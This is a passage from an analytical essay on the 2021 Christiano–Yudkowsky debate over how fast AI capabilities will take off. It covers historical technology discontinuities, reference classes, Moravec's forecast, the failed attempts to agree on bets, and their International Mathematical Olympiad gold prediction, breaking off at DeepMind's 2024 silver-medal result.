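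The survey gives Christiano some support on where jumps occur. Sixteen trends measured a feature of a product that wasn't its main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its job, and averaged 0.3. This is what he would expect if people mostly try to improve what they care about. But six trends are very few, and Grace left open whether more effort makes jumps rarer, which is the claim Christiano needed. The survey included only two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either. It left out Go, where Christiano's own best guess put AlphaGo Zero about ten years ahead of the trend.

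The way some of the jumps happened supports Yudkowsky more. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919, when their range reached about 1,600 miles. The transatlantic speed record then jumped, because it reflected 16 years of improvement at once. The missile is an even better example for him. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aeroplane on that route in the survey's record had averaged 288 knots, and nobody could have built a missile that crossed only slightly faster.

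In both cases, steady progress in one quantity had no effect on another until the first passed a threshold. Yudkowsky expected something similar of AI and the economy. Grace noted, however, that someone tracking the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone had an equivalent chart for AGI.

### Measures, boundaries and hindsight

The same invention can look abrupt or ordinary depending on the measure, as Yudkowsky suspected of the atomic bomb. AI Impacts put nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. It found no clear sign of progress in explosive power per dollar, though it considered the evidence on cost weak. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message, but a message longer than about 1,400 words would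 have arrived sooner by ship.

None of these measures is wrong. Christiano was forecasting the growth of a whole economy, for which cost matters more, while Yudkowsky was forecasting what one system could do on its own, which is closer to the power of a single bomb. Each man therefore partly assumed his conclusion by favouring the measure he did.

Readers of the logs raised a similar problem with Christiano's rule about crowding, which depends on how a "field" is defined. When the Wright brothers started work, few people were building powered aeroplanes, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. One reader argued that after a sudden AI takeoff, somebody could still defend the rule by saying that AI had been crowded but the particular technique that won had not, in which case no outcome could disprove the rule.

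Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on this in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He imagined 100 startups with $10 billion between them, one of which spends $100 million and finds an idea ten times as efficient as anyone else's, and asked whether that was a small amount of work or a large one. Christiano said it was small, and that he would count the result as an innovation of the kind he expected to become rare. In replies to readers, he likewise defined the surprise as a little-known technology suddenly overtaking the best existing one at a task people care about. This definition largely solves the problem, because it includes everyone trying to do the task, whatever method they use, so nobody can narrow the comparison afterwards to fit the winner.

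The size of a jump depends on the shape of the earlier trend, which somebody has to choose in hindsight. By Grace's rounded figures, the power of explosives rose from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT over a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached 4,500 times. If the old trend was a straight line, adding 1.5 every thousand years, the bomb was 3 million years ahead. If it was exponential, doubling every 500 years, the bomb was about 5,600 years ahead. The bomb is an enormous jump either way, but smaller jumps can disappear. The *Great Eastern*'s lead of 400 years shrinks to 11 or 13 if ship sizes were following a hyperbola, a curve that rises faster and faster and reaches infinity at a fixed date. Christiano expected AI progress to accelerate in roughly that way. Measured against such a curve, even a very sudden takeoff might not count as much of a discontinuity.

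Christiano told Yudkowsky how he expected their arguments to go. No measure that people were tracking would jump, but Yudkowsky would point to some new application. Christiano would say the application fit the deep learning trend if you extended the trend backwards. Yudkowsky would object that nobody had been measuring it before, and Christiano would answer that nobody had bothered because the method had been worse than the old ones until two years earlier.

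Yudkowsky accepted that trends can give real foresight when people already have a steady graph, know what a particular level on it means, and are close to that level compared with the length of the graph so far. Otherwise, he thought, historians fit inventions like the Wright Flyer into a grand story only afterwards.

### Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky used Moravec's *Mind Children* as a counterexample to trend extrapolation, but 33 years after the book was published, he and Christiano read it differently. Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations a second. He expected the price of that much computing power to fall from $10 million just before 2010 to $1,000 by 2030, halving every 18 months.

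In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has an imaginary Moravec predict that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". In the comments, Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He thought Moravec's surrounding text pointed to large effects from AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Yudkowsky told another commenter that Moravec might have pushed his dates back in a later book, after ten years had made the earlier ones look less likely.

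The 1988 book supports Christiano. Kokotajlo skimmed it during the argument and found that Moravec expected a personal computer to match the brain's computing power in 2028. Moravec also expected that within 50 years robots with human intelligence would be common and machines would surpass people in every important way. His 2010 date applies only to expensive hardware. Yudkowsky could still argue that a laboratory computer with humanlike power in 2010 ought to have produced humanlike AI soon afterwards. But Moravec thought that AI progress depended on the cheap computers most researchers could afford.

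By 2017, a graphics card costing about $700 could already perform 11 trillion operations a second, although of a less flexible kind than Moravec had in mind. No humanlike AI appeared that year, so Yudkowsky was right that computing power alone was not enough. Moravec's dates nevertheless look respectable now. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that most current forecasts for AGI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If Moravec's forecast turns out to be right, it will be partly because two errors offset each other. Computers became cheap sooner than he projected, but the leading AI models need far more than the 10 trillion operations a second he assumed.

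Looking back at Cotra's long forecast, the main target of Yudkowsky's essay, Alexander judged that its assumptions had mostly held up against its critics, but that its central date, in the 2050s, was no longer plausible. So a careful extrapolation from 2020 may prove less accurate than a rough one from 1988. That is awkward for Yudkowsky, whose subtitle called such forecasts "The Trick That Never Works", but it is also a reason not to judge a method by one lucky date.

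Shulman defended the method in the comments. He said AI progress depends on computing power, researchers' labour and time, and that forecasters should pay most attention to computing power because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. Christiano added chess results showing that the relative importance of hardware and algorithms depends on the question. With modern algorithms, winning the 1995 computer chess championship would take about 50 times less computing power than the actual winner used. Modern hardware would cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000, which makes hardware look much more important. For playing at the 2015 level, however, better algorithms look more important, because the old ones can't reach that level however much hardware they run on.

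### Do bridges say anything about algorithms?

Bensinger had a more basic objection. He didn't see how the sizes of bridges and ships could be evidence about whether there is an undiscovered algorithm, unlike current methods, that can do science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about computer science, and he saw no reason why bridges or ships would differ in size between a universe where it exists and one where it doesn't.

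Yudkowsky strongly agreed, and said he discussed ships only to understand how Christiano and Shulman were thinking. He imagined the two of them when hominids first appeared, comparing how high different species fly to estimate the odds that one species would leave the atmosphere.

Cotra replied that the survey was about how often somebody finds a far better method when many people are already putting resources into a problem, and that it did not assume much similarity between bridges and AI. Shulman's "separate, additional miracle" argument applies here too, because the past discoveries he was averaging over included those in computer science. He added that AI programs had passed human ability in many areas over decades of effort, instead of in all of them at once. He accepted that some milestones would fall in unusually easy stretches, as when neural networks moved to graphics chips and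 AlexNet followed, but he thought most would not.

Bensinger had himself suggested one way bridges could be relevant. If the world is generally hard to understand and exploit, inventors will make small gains in both bridges and algorithms for that same reason. Ngo thought this was partly right, but added that history also shows how rare great leaps of insight are and how people tend to misjudge new inventions.

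Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion in late September and continued it for several days. Bensinger asked everyone to imagine an alien in 1800 who announces that new physics will one day allow bombs able to destroy a city, and to consider whether the first such bomb would also destroy the Earth. He thought that even a little uncertain knowledge of the physics would help more in answering this than the whole history of boats and buildings. Similarly, someone standing in a bookshop shouldn't doubt that it sells books just because most shops don't.

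Shah thought history should still provide the starting point. If 1 past technology in 20 had caused a sudden, enormous change, he would start with a 5% chance that AI would do the same and adjust as he learned more. As an analogy, he used the claim that a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about her should put the chance below 10%, but raise it a lot on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

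The two positions are compatible. A 1 in 20 chance means odds of 1 to 19. If you then learn something that is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. The starting point still matters, but one strong piece of evidence about the case can move the estimate far from it. By the end, Shah agreed with Bensinger about the bomb. He thought their disagreement was about whether human-level intelligence involves anything comparable to new physics, and he guessed that it doesn't. He saw no reason to think the brain was different in kind from an ordinary neural network. Bensinger answered that no new physics was necessary, because humans had already shown what general intelligence can do.

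Bensinger objected to the word "bonkers", which Christiano had used about threshold models of AI. He said he would not have objected to someone giving Yudkowsky's kind of world a 25% chance. Christiano's probabilities were more moderate than his language. He gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, though only part of that was for anything as abrupt as Yudkowsky described.

### Choosing a class without assuming the answer

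The members of a useful reference class share whatever made them fast or slow. Alexander's joke about the turtle and the tiger, in his 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, uses traits that have nothing to do with how fast AI will arrive, namely having a metal case and being dangerous. Christiano thought speed depended on how many people were working on the thing being measured, while Yudkowsky thought it depended on whether a device does almost nothing until its last part is in place.

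A researcher could test both ideas without deciding in advance what AI resembles. The researcher would start with a list of technologies chosen without regard to whether they had jumps. For each one, somebody who hadn't seen the later data would estimate how much money was going into the task and whether success depended on crossing a threshold. The researcher could then check which of the two predicts jumps better. AI Impacts had much of the necessary data, but Grace left the question about effort for later. Even a clear result would not show whether AGI lies beyond a threshold, because that depends on facts about AI.

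The size of the reference class also matters. Yudkowsky thought that natural selection, humans and AGI formed "an obvious set", but admitted that the data were "too scarce for legit outside viewing". Only two of the three have happened. Christiano asked why *Homo erectus* and modern AI weren't in the set, since including them would turn one big step into several smaller ones. His own class has hundreds of members, but none is a technology that took over its own research. It is the better guide to how AI improves while people do most of the work, but a much weaker guide to what happens afterwards.

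Another drawback of old cases was that both men already knew the outcomes. Yudkowsky remarked that each of them thought his own view fitted the present world very well and expected that the other's would have predicted it less well. Christiano replied that if someone considered his way of reasoning "garbage empirically", they "ought to be willing to bet about something".

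## Which bets were proposed, and why was none decisive?

Christiano said he offered to bet on anything largely out of frustration at hearing that reality kept surprising people like him. On the evening of 14 September 2021, while reading "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky wrote that the essay would persuade the sort of people Hanson had persuaded in 2008. He added that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had later caught those people "flatfooted". Christiano began that night's conversation by disputing this. He thought any predictions about 2015–2020 based on Yudkowsky's views would have been much more wrong than right, and he offered to bet on 2025.

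Yudkowsky replied that those years had gone even further his way than he had expected, which he counted as his own mistake. Christiano wanted him to say in advance what would happen next, or stop claiming that events had proved him right. A week later, Christiano argued that if the two agreed on every question about the near future, neither could have the better track record.

Yudkowsky hoped to find signs that people working on AI safety could use, many years before the end, to tell which forecast was coming true. Christiano offered to bet on the economic value of language models and coding models after two, five and ten years, and on benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries and the price of computing power. He said Yudkowsky could name any other quantity instead.

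### Codex and world growth

Christiano and Yudkowsky first tried to find a bet about Codex. Christiano expected its income to double annually, and Yudkowsky said he might be willing to bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted a single threshold, with one of them betting above it and the other below. He would be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if Codex failed to make money, and only a big jump in its value would count against his view.

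Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential, that Yudkowsky should win if it looked jumpier, and that five years of stagnation should count for neither. He asked how to measure jumpiness, and they never settled on a way. They could have invented a rule, such as a win for Yudkowsky if income more than quadrupled in any year after it passed $10 million, but both doubted that income was the right thing to measure. Christiano thought programmers might adopt Codex slowly even if its abilities jumped, which would make the bet unfair to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky added that competition could keep earnings low however useful the product became.

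Christiano proposed a bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year before doom. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic and to check how much growth normally varied. He said his view didn't forbid 10% growth, but if AI had clearly caused it, he would feel fairly comfortable agreeing that it looked like the start of Christiano's forecast. Christiano himself saw the bet's main problem, that Yudkowsky couldn't win until the world ended.

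Christiano tried to fix this in the comments on his 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He offered to bet that world output would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Four years at 10% compound to 46%, so this condition is easier to meet than a four-year doubling. Yudkowsky would win once it was clear there was no time left for four such years. That might happen if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

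Christiano admitted that the bet was still unsatisfying because it would pay out only right before the end and on somewhat arbitrary conditions. A later deadline would have raised his probability but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. If the 2045 deadline passed with neither fast growth nor disaster, Yudkowsky would presumably collect the money even though nothing had happened to support his view of takeoff.

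### Trends that might break upward

Cotra thought benchmarks would be easier to bet on. She suggested MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems for testing language models, and was surprised that Yudkowsky wouldn't bet on faster progress than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky first wanted to check that his own forecast would differ from Christiano's. If a benchmark already had two years of data, he wouldn't necessarily predict a break in the trend. He also expected researchers to aim at whatever the benchmark measured, which would keep scores on trend even if the scores stopped reflecting real ability.

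Christiano planned to forecast scores on the MATH benchmark from how scores improved as models grew and how much larger people would make the models. Cotra therefore proposed betting on the relationship between size and score, so that a surprise in spending wouldn't decide the result. Yudkowsky still had no particular reason to expect MATH to be the benchmark that broke from its trend, and he said that in 2015 he couldn't have picked out Go in advance either.

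Cotra proposed choosing several benchmarks and betting on how many would break upward within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle, but he worried about how Christiano would define a "break" and what probabilities they would assign. He also said he might not take such a bet himself. He thought other people might look at Christiano's odds and be surprised at how unpredictable Christiano believed the world to be. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky gave him any way of counting upward breaks, they had a bet.

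Yudkowsky also thought that someone who expected a smooth future should be willing to sell cheap financial options, contracts that pay out if a price moves far enough, as insurance against sharp moves, including falls in the American stock market. Christiano was willing to sell options on sharp rises at better than market odds. He was less willing to sell options on falls, because money is worth more after a crash. Cotra pointed out that Christiano trusted market prices more than Yudkowsky did, so he had no reason to sell below them.

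This test had little to do with AI, since Christiano had predicted smooth progress in technology, not in share prices. Yudkowsky was also confused that someone who expected explosive growth would sell bets on sharp rises. Christiano explained that he already stood to gain from such growth because he had invested heavily in AI companies. He thought Yudkowsky should be surprised that their shares kept rising, but Yudkowsky believed a colleague who broadly shared his views had bought such shares too.

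### From competent to best in the world

Yudkowsky's most specific suggestion was about how long AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating every human at it. He predicted that this period would keep getting shorter, as he believed it had between chess and Go. Christiano liked the idea a lot and asked which task to use. He suggested measuring the time from the level of the world's 10,000th-best player to the top ten for chess, and the time from replacing engineers paid $50,000 a year to replacing those paid $500,000 for programming.

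Yudkowsky objected that a chess program plays the whole game, whereas Codex did only part of a programmer's job. He also expected that someone would collect the data and find that the time AI took to move between levels of human skill was shrinking. Yudkowsky would then say that he had predicted this, and Christiano would say that he had simply extended the same curve. Yudkowsky thought Christiano should have to predict constant times, but Christiano had never claimed this. Christiano asked for numbers instead, such as the time AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two months later, the Olympiad became the subject of the only disagreement on which both named probabilities.

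They came close to another bet on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof before any AI-driven boom would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one in three chance that a machine proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. With those numbers, a proof coming first would have favoured Yudkowsky's view by 2.7 to 1.

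But Yudkowsky was confident only that the growth wouldn't come first. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 65% if the end was relatively far off and 40% if it was within about five years, since people would have less time to get around to producing one. Those figures are only about 2 and 1.2 times Christiano's one-third. Christiano then said a proof wouldn't surprise him much, because he expected 7% growth to come relatively late. A machine proof before any such growth would therefore be weak evidence about which man was right.

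Machine translation seemed a promising subject for a bet because Christiano had said that no new idea in the field should still be worth a tenfold increase in computing power. Yudkowsky described a test case in which DeepMind released an excellent translator in 2023 that needed a twelfth of the computing power in training to match the previous best system. Christiano agreed that it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat its sister laboratory Google Brain by a factor of ten within a year.

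Christiano and Yudkowsky then worried that nobody would publish the necessary data, since few companies would train an expensive model just to repeat an old result. Both agreed that matching the old result with a tenth of the computing power would be more impressive than showing that an old system couldn't catch up even with ten times the power. Yudkowsky would find the second result less surprising because he expected old methods to hit a ceiling. Christiano worried that only the second kind of result might appear in the next few years.

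In November, Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was a text translator about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He guessed it would cost around a cent a word and earn the whole industry tens of millions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky also expected good translation and small profits, so again they had no disagreement to bet on.

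Christiano made other forecasts that Yudkowsky didn't oppose. He gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of full self-driving by 2024. He also expected the chipmaker Nvidia to fall behind other companies exposed to AI as rivals reduced its profit margins. That forecast turned out badly wrong. Yudkowsky had no counter-prediction about Nvidia, but said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. By the same standard, the miss should count against Christiano, but it isn't evidence for Yudkowsky's view of takeoff.

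Another attempt at a bet concerned the design of future language models. GPT-3 seemed not to understand what was going on. Christiano thought greater size and modest adjustments could fix this in its successors, while Yudkowsky expected them to need at least one big change in design. To clarify what counted as big, Christiano listed possible changes and Yudkowsky rated them. For example, Yudkowsky counted layers that solve optimisation problems internally as a big change, but not a version of an existing model that reused its layers. Christiano concluded that, by these standards, the field was already making more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky replied that big changes often bring only small improvements. A successful GPT-5 would therefore contain a big change whichever of them was right, so a bet on that could not distinguish their views.

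### Signs instead of bets

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano start at the end and work backwards. Each would name events that would make the world feel more like the other's forecast, even if his own view allowed them. This worked better than looking for bets.

| Event | Whose forecast it would favour |
|---|---|
| One AGI project costs more than $50 billion | Christiano's, slightly |
| One AGI project costs $10 trillion | Christiano's, by perhaps 20 to 1 |
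| Ordinary, fairly good programmers earn $20 million a year | Christiano's |
| Tesla prepares a factory that can copy itself, including its mines, chips and solar panels | Christiano's |
| AI could run a factory that builds factories, but has little economic effect | Yudkowsky's |
| AI can fully replace programmers, but total investment in improving it is still small | Yudkowsky's |
| One DeepMind demonstration creates ten times as much value as the company's research costs | Yudkowsky's |
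| AI passes a Turing test run by people trying hard to catch it out | Neither; both expected this only very late |

Most of the events in the table are extreme, and Christiano didn't expect all of the ones on his side. In his reply under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he said that he never expected many programmers to earn $10 million, and that nobody would spend $10 trillion training one model until people had faced the dangers of alignment. He suggested betting on milder versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion, and assumed that Yudkowsky thought these much less likely than he did. He thought results like these usually weaken a view of the world a little rather than refute it.

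Each man's estimates also influenced the other's. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano's estimate for AI spending would be something as shocking as $10 trillion. After reading this, Christiano estimated about $10 trillion for the whole project of building transformative AI. Earlier, Christiano had said how far he expected costs to fall when robots replaced workers, and Yudkowsky complained that he could no longer make an independent guess. After that, they began hiding their estimates behind Discord's spoiler tags.

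They also agreed to talk loosely about the next three years and have somebody review the conversation afterwards. If one endorsed the other's prediction, it wouldn't count for either side. Christiano predicted driverless cars and trucks everywhere, half as many people working in warehouses, and robots doing perhaps half of the human work in manufacturing. He gave no dates for most of these predictions, so a reviewer in 2024 would have had little to score.

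### Why the terms kept failing

For the near future, both men forecast as good forecasters do, by looking at the data and assuming that next year would mostly continue the trend. Christiano said he would extrapolate trends everywhere. Yudkowsky replied that he could get the same forecast from any superforecaster, and that he was more interested in where Christiano disagreed with them. Christiano said he expected to beat superforecasters on most machine learning questions and would bet against their forecasts.

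Shulman pointed Christiano and Yudkowsky to an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus. They could have gone through its questions, with Christiano saying where he thought the crowd was wrong. But Yudkowsky had to leave for lunch, feeling "burned and harried" after answering several people at once, and Christiano thought it would be more useful to go back to the arguments. Yudkowsky had also decided that learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields wasn't a good use of his effort.

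Their forecasts differed most about the period just before the end, when, as Yudkowsky said, "bets can no longer settle". He had partly solved this problem in an earlier bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether AI would destroy the world before 2030. Caplan paid him $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. The growth bet could have worked the same way, with Christiano paying at the start and Yudkowsky repaying him with interest if fast growth came before disaster. Observers would still have learned nothing until either fast growth or disaster came.

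Yudkowsky also presented his view as mostly uncertainty. He said it was daring enough to claim to know anything about the future, and that he didn't "know numbers". He thought Christiano was the one who believed in an orderly world, and so should make narrower predictions. Cotra disagreed, arguing that Yudkowsky was more confident than Christiano that powerful AGI would come soon, so he should be able to make some strong prediction that Christiano would reject.

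Even though he was uncertain, Yudkowsky could have bet on large surprises if he thought they were more common than Christiano did, accepting a small loss each time something ordinary happened. Christiano made this point in November, when he said that the value of a surprising result as evidence depended on exactly how uncertain Yudkowsky was. Without a number for that uncertainty, Yudkowsky could count surprises in his favour, but nobody could say how much ordinary results should count against him.

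Earnings would normally have been a convenient measure for the bets, because they let people compare a translator with a robot or a medical program. But Yudkowsky's views on regulation ruled out much of their use, and by the end of the first night Christiano had realised that this removed many of the easiest bets. Earnings had been his only general way of showing that people cared about a task. Without them, any result could lead to an argument about whether anybody had really been trying.

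Christiano and Yudkowsky had no shared concept of a rate of AI progress. Christiano asked whether they could compare AI systems in 2021 and 2022 and say how fast the field was moving. Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He had a rough feeling that progress had been faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but couldn't say what had been faster. Christiano offered two measures: how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task was falling, and how quickly results were improving for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "cool" to know but wasn't obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano's forecast was about when AI would double the rate of progress, so any bet on it needed a definition of that rate that Yudkowsky accepted.

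### What twenty benchmarks could have shown

Cotra's portfolio avoided most of these problems. It would have been settled within three years, it didn't depend on regulation, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have had to guess which benchmark would jump. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 benchmarks, Christiano gives each a 10% chance of jumping, Yudkowsky gives each 25%, and the jumps are independent.

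If five benchmarks break, the likelihood ratio is (0.25/0.10)⁵ × (0.75/0.90)¹⁵, or about 6.3, so that result is about six times as probable on Yudkowsky's numbers as on Christiano's.

| Benchmarks that break, out of 20 | Probability at 10% each | Probability at 25% each | Result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.3% | Christiano, 38 to 1 |
| 2 | 29% | 6.7% | Christiano, 4.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 19% | 13% | Christiano, 1.4 to 1 |
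| 4 | 9.0% | 19% | Yudkowsky, 2.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 20% | Yudkowsky, 6.3 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.9% | 17% | Yudkowsky, 19 to 1 |

Each extra break multiplies the ratio by three in Yudkowsky's favour. Either man could win this bet if a few benchmarks jumped and most stayed on trend. But if both had given each benchmark a 10% chance of a break, every ratio would be 1, and even six breaks would give no reason to trust one man over the other. The proposal required a probability from each man, and neither gave one.

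The benchmarks would also have to be fairly different from one another, because a new design like the transformer might improve scores on many language tasks at once. Suppose the 20 benchmarks formed four groups of five, and all five in a group always broke together. Five breaks would then count as one event out of four, and the ratio would fall from 6.3 to about 1.4.

Yudkowsky expected the two numbers to come out the same, because both of them would look up how often benchmarks had broken in the past and use that rate. He would then complain that Christiano's theory, without the data, should have predicted fewer breaks, and Christiano would say that Yudkowsky's should have predicted more. To avoid this, Yudkowsky suggested that they forecast old trends without seeing the graphs. Somebody would tell them only the values for 2010 and 2011, and they would guess what came next. This would have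 tested their instincts instead of their ability to look things up, as long as they chose subjects neither already knew, but they didn't pursue it.

### Was Yudkowsky avoiding the question?

The argument continued in the comments after MIRI published the logs. Yudkowsky asked Christiano which abilities he expected language models to gain in the next five years just from becoming larger. Christiano was happy to give his opinion on any examples Yudkowsky named, but he disliked being asked for predictions when Yudkowsky made none. Yudkowsky replied that the future was mostly unpredictable. He said the final stage could begin in 2022 and be over by 2024, and that this might sound bold but only expressed his ignorance.

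Yudkowsky did offer one guess, that GPT-3 already understood text well enough for the same knowledge to support very good translation. Christiano didn't find that surprising either, and asked for examples of bad translations that Yudkowsky expected to improve. Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano write up his own view of the next five years. If Yudkowsky disagreed with it, they would have a bet, and if he didn't, Christiano could still get credit for being right. Christiano asked what he would learn if 2 out of 20 guesses like Yudkowsky's came true. Without probabilities or a rival forecast, he said, he couldn't tell from the result whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky.

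He was right about comparing the two of them, as the example with 20 benchmarks shows. But he could have published his own probabilities without anyone's agreement, and readers could have checked whether the events he called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time.

Others soon made the same complaint. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who warns of a recession without saying when it will come, then takes credit every time the market falls. Jotto999 argued that forecasters should earn prestige by making predictions in advance, wording them so that people agree on whether they came true, attaching probabilities, and making enough of them to rule out luck or selective quotation.

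A defender of Yudkowsky replied that it can be easier to predict an eventual outcome than the steps leading to it. For example, people could have used physics to predict that a probe would one day reach the Moon without being able to predict how good rockets would be in five years. The defender also objected that it was unfair to single out one person when almost nobody in the field met Jotto999's standard.

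Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, criticised Yudkowsky's record more directly in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, also from 2022. He had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and came to think the record was worse than he had realised. He later explained how he had found his examples, because this affects how representative they are. A list of failures collected after forming a bad impression is unrepresentative in much the same way as a list of successes that the forecaster remembers. Neither list meets the four conditions in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*.

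The comparison with the Moon probe defends Yudkowsky's theory well, because a theory can be right about how AI ends up without predicting Codex's income next year. But it doesn't defend his claim that events had repeatedly surprised people like Christiano. If his view made the same predictions as Christiano's about 2015–2020, those years couldn't have supported it over Christiano's. Christiano said on the first night that he could accept a disagreement with no visible consequences until late, but that Yudkowsky then shouldn't claim credit for good predictions. Yudkowsky later softened the claim, explaining that he was trying to say instead that he did badly when he applied Christiano's way of thinking himself, and that he didn't understand how it led to some conclusions and not others.

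The rest of Yudkowsky's conduct doesn't amount to evasion. He proposed bets on shrinking times to mastery, the Riemann hypothesis and several of the signs in the table, and some of those could only have helped Christiano. Christiano was sometimes unhelpful too. When Yudkowsky asked what shouldn't happen before a four-year doubling, Christiano first said only that nothing big enough to cause one should happen. He later gave better answers, including prototype factories that build new factories in under two years, and AI systems that can repeat the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human help.

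Christiano also found it strange that Yudkowsky claimed to know a deep truth about AGI that ordinary trends would miss, but knew of no similar truths about anything else. One reader who leaned towards Yudkowsky gave an example from economics. In the 1960s, economists relied on a curve showing that inflation was high when unemployment was low. In 1967 and 1968, Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman each worked out from theory that this relationship would break down, and in the 1970s it did. The same reader was willing to bet on a sudden jump in how long scientists can keep mice alive, because he thought most diseases of ageing had a common cause. So people who distrust surface trends can sometimes make a checkable prediction, years in advance, about which one will break.

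In their November 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they found no clean disagreement that would be settled before the end.

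## What did the Math Olympiad prediction settle?

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a contest for school pupils, who have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold.

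### A few hours' thought each

Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% that an AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing public challenge to build an AI that could win gold. He said he would have to look into the matter before going higher. When he noticed that the rules required developers to publish the AI before the contest began, he set that condition aside and kept his figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

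Christiano at first thought that a gold medal was well over five years away and out of reach by 2025. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he raised his estimate to 8% for a gold in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of them. Christiano had competed in the IMO in 2008, and in a 2025 comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market where people bet play money on the question, he called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He added that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of Christiano's that Yudkowsky most disagreed with, which made it more likely than most to be wrong.

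Christiano wrote up the two forecasts in February 2022, after OpenAI announced that it had solved some formal olympiad problems. His post was titled *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, but neither man staked any money. The winner would get a definite amount of credit as a forecaster, unlike the unquantified "Bayes point" Yudkowsky had granted over EfficientZero.

### How much credit was at stake?

Christiano measured the credit in bits, each of which doubles one forecaster's weight relative to the other's. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, because he had thought the event twice as likely as Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bit, which he rounded to an eighth.

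The same scoring works as a wager. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 tokens and they bet at the average of their forecasts, 12%. Christiano then risks 333 tokens to win 45. After a gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 tokens and Christiano 667, a ratio of two to one. Without one, Christiano has 1,045 and Yudkowsky 955. Anyone who thought the chance of a gold was above about 12% should therefore have expected Yudkowsky to gain tokens on average.

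One reader of the post thought a full bit was far too large an update. Neither man had put much effort into the question, so this reader would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by only about 1.05 (0.07 bits) after a gold, and by more for a gold in 2022 than for one in 2025. Christiano largely agreed. He moved the doubling of weights to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way. The forecasts reflected a few hours of thinking by each man, so comparing them is a poor test of their wider views.

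Yudkowsky's "at least" also made the prediction harder to score. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and asked him to name a higher probability in advance if so. At 32%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.44 if none did. Yudkowsky didn't revise his figure, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

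Yudkowsky's 16% wasn't an unusual estimate, either. One reader thought most people working in deep learning would give a higher number, and another estimated 30%. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian view. If most of the field agreed with Yudkowsky, a gold medal would be little reason to trust him in particular.

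### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

The first serious result came in July 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems that together solved four of the six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved the other three. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People first translated the problems into formal language.

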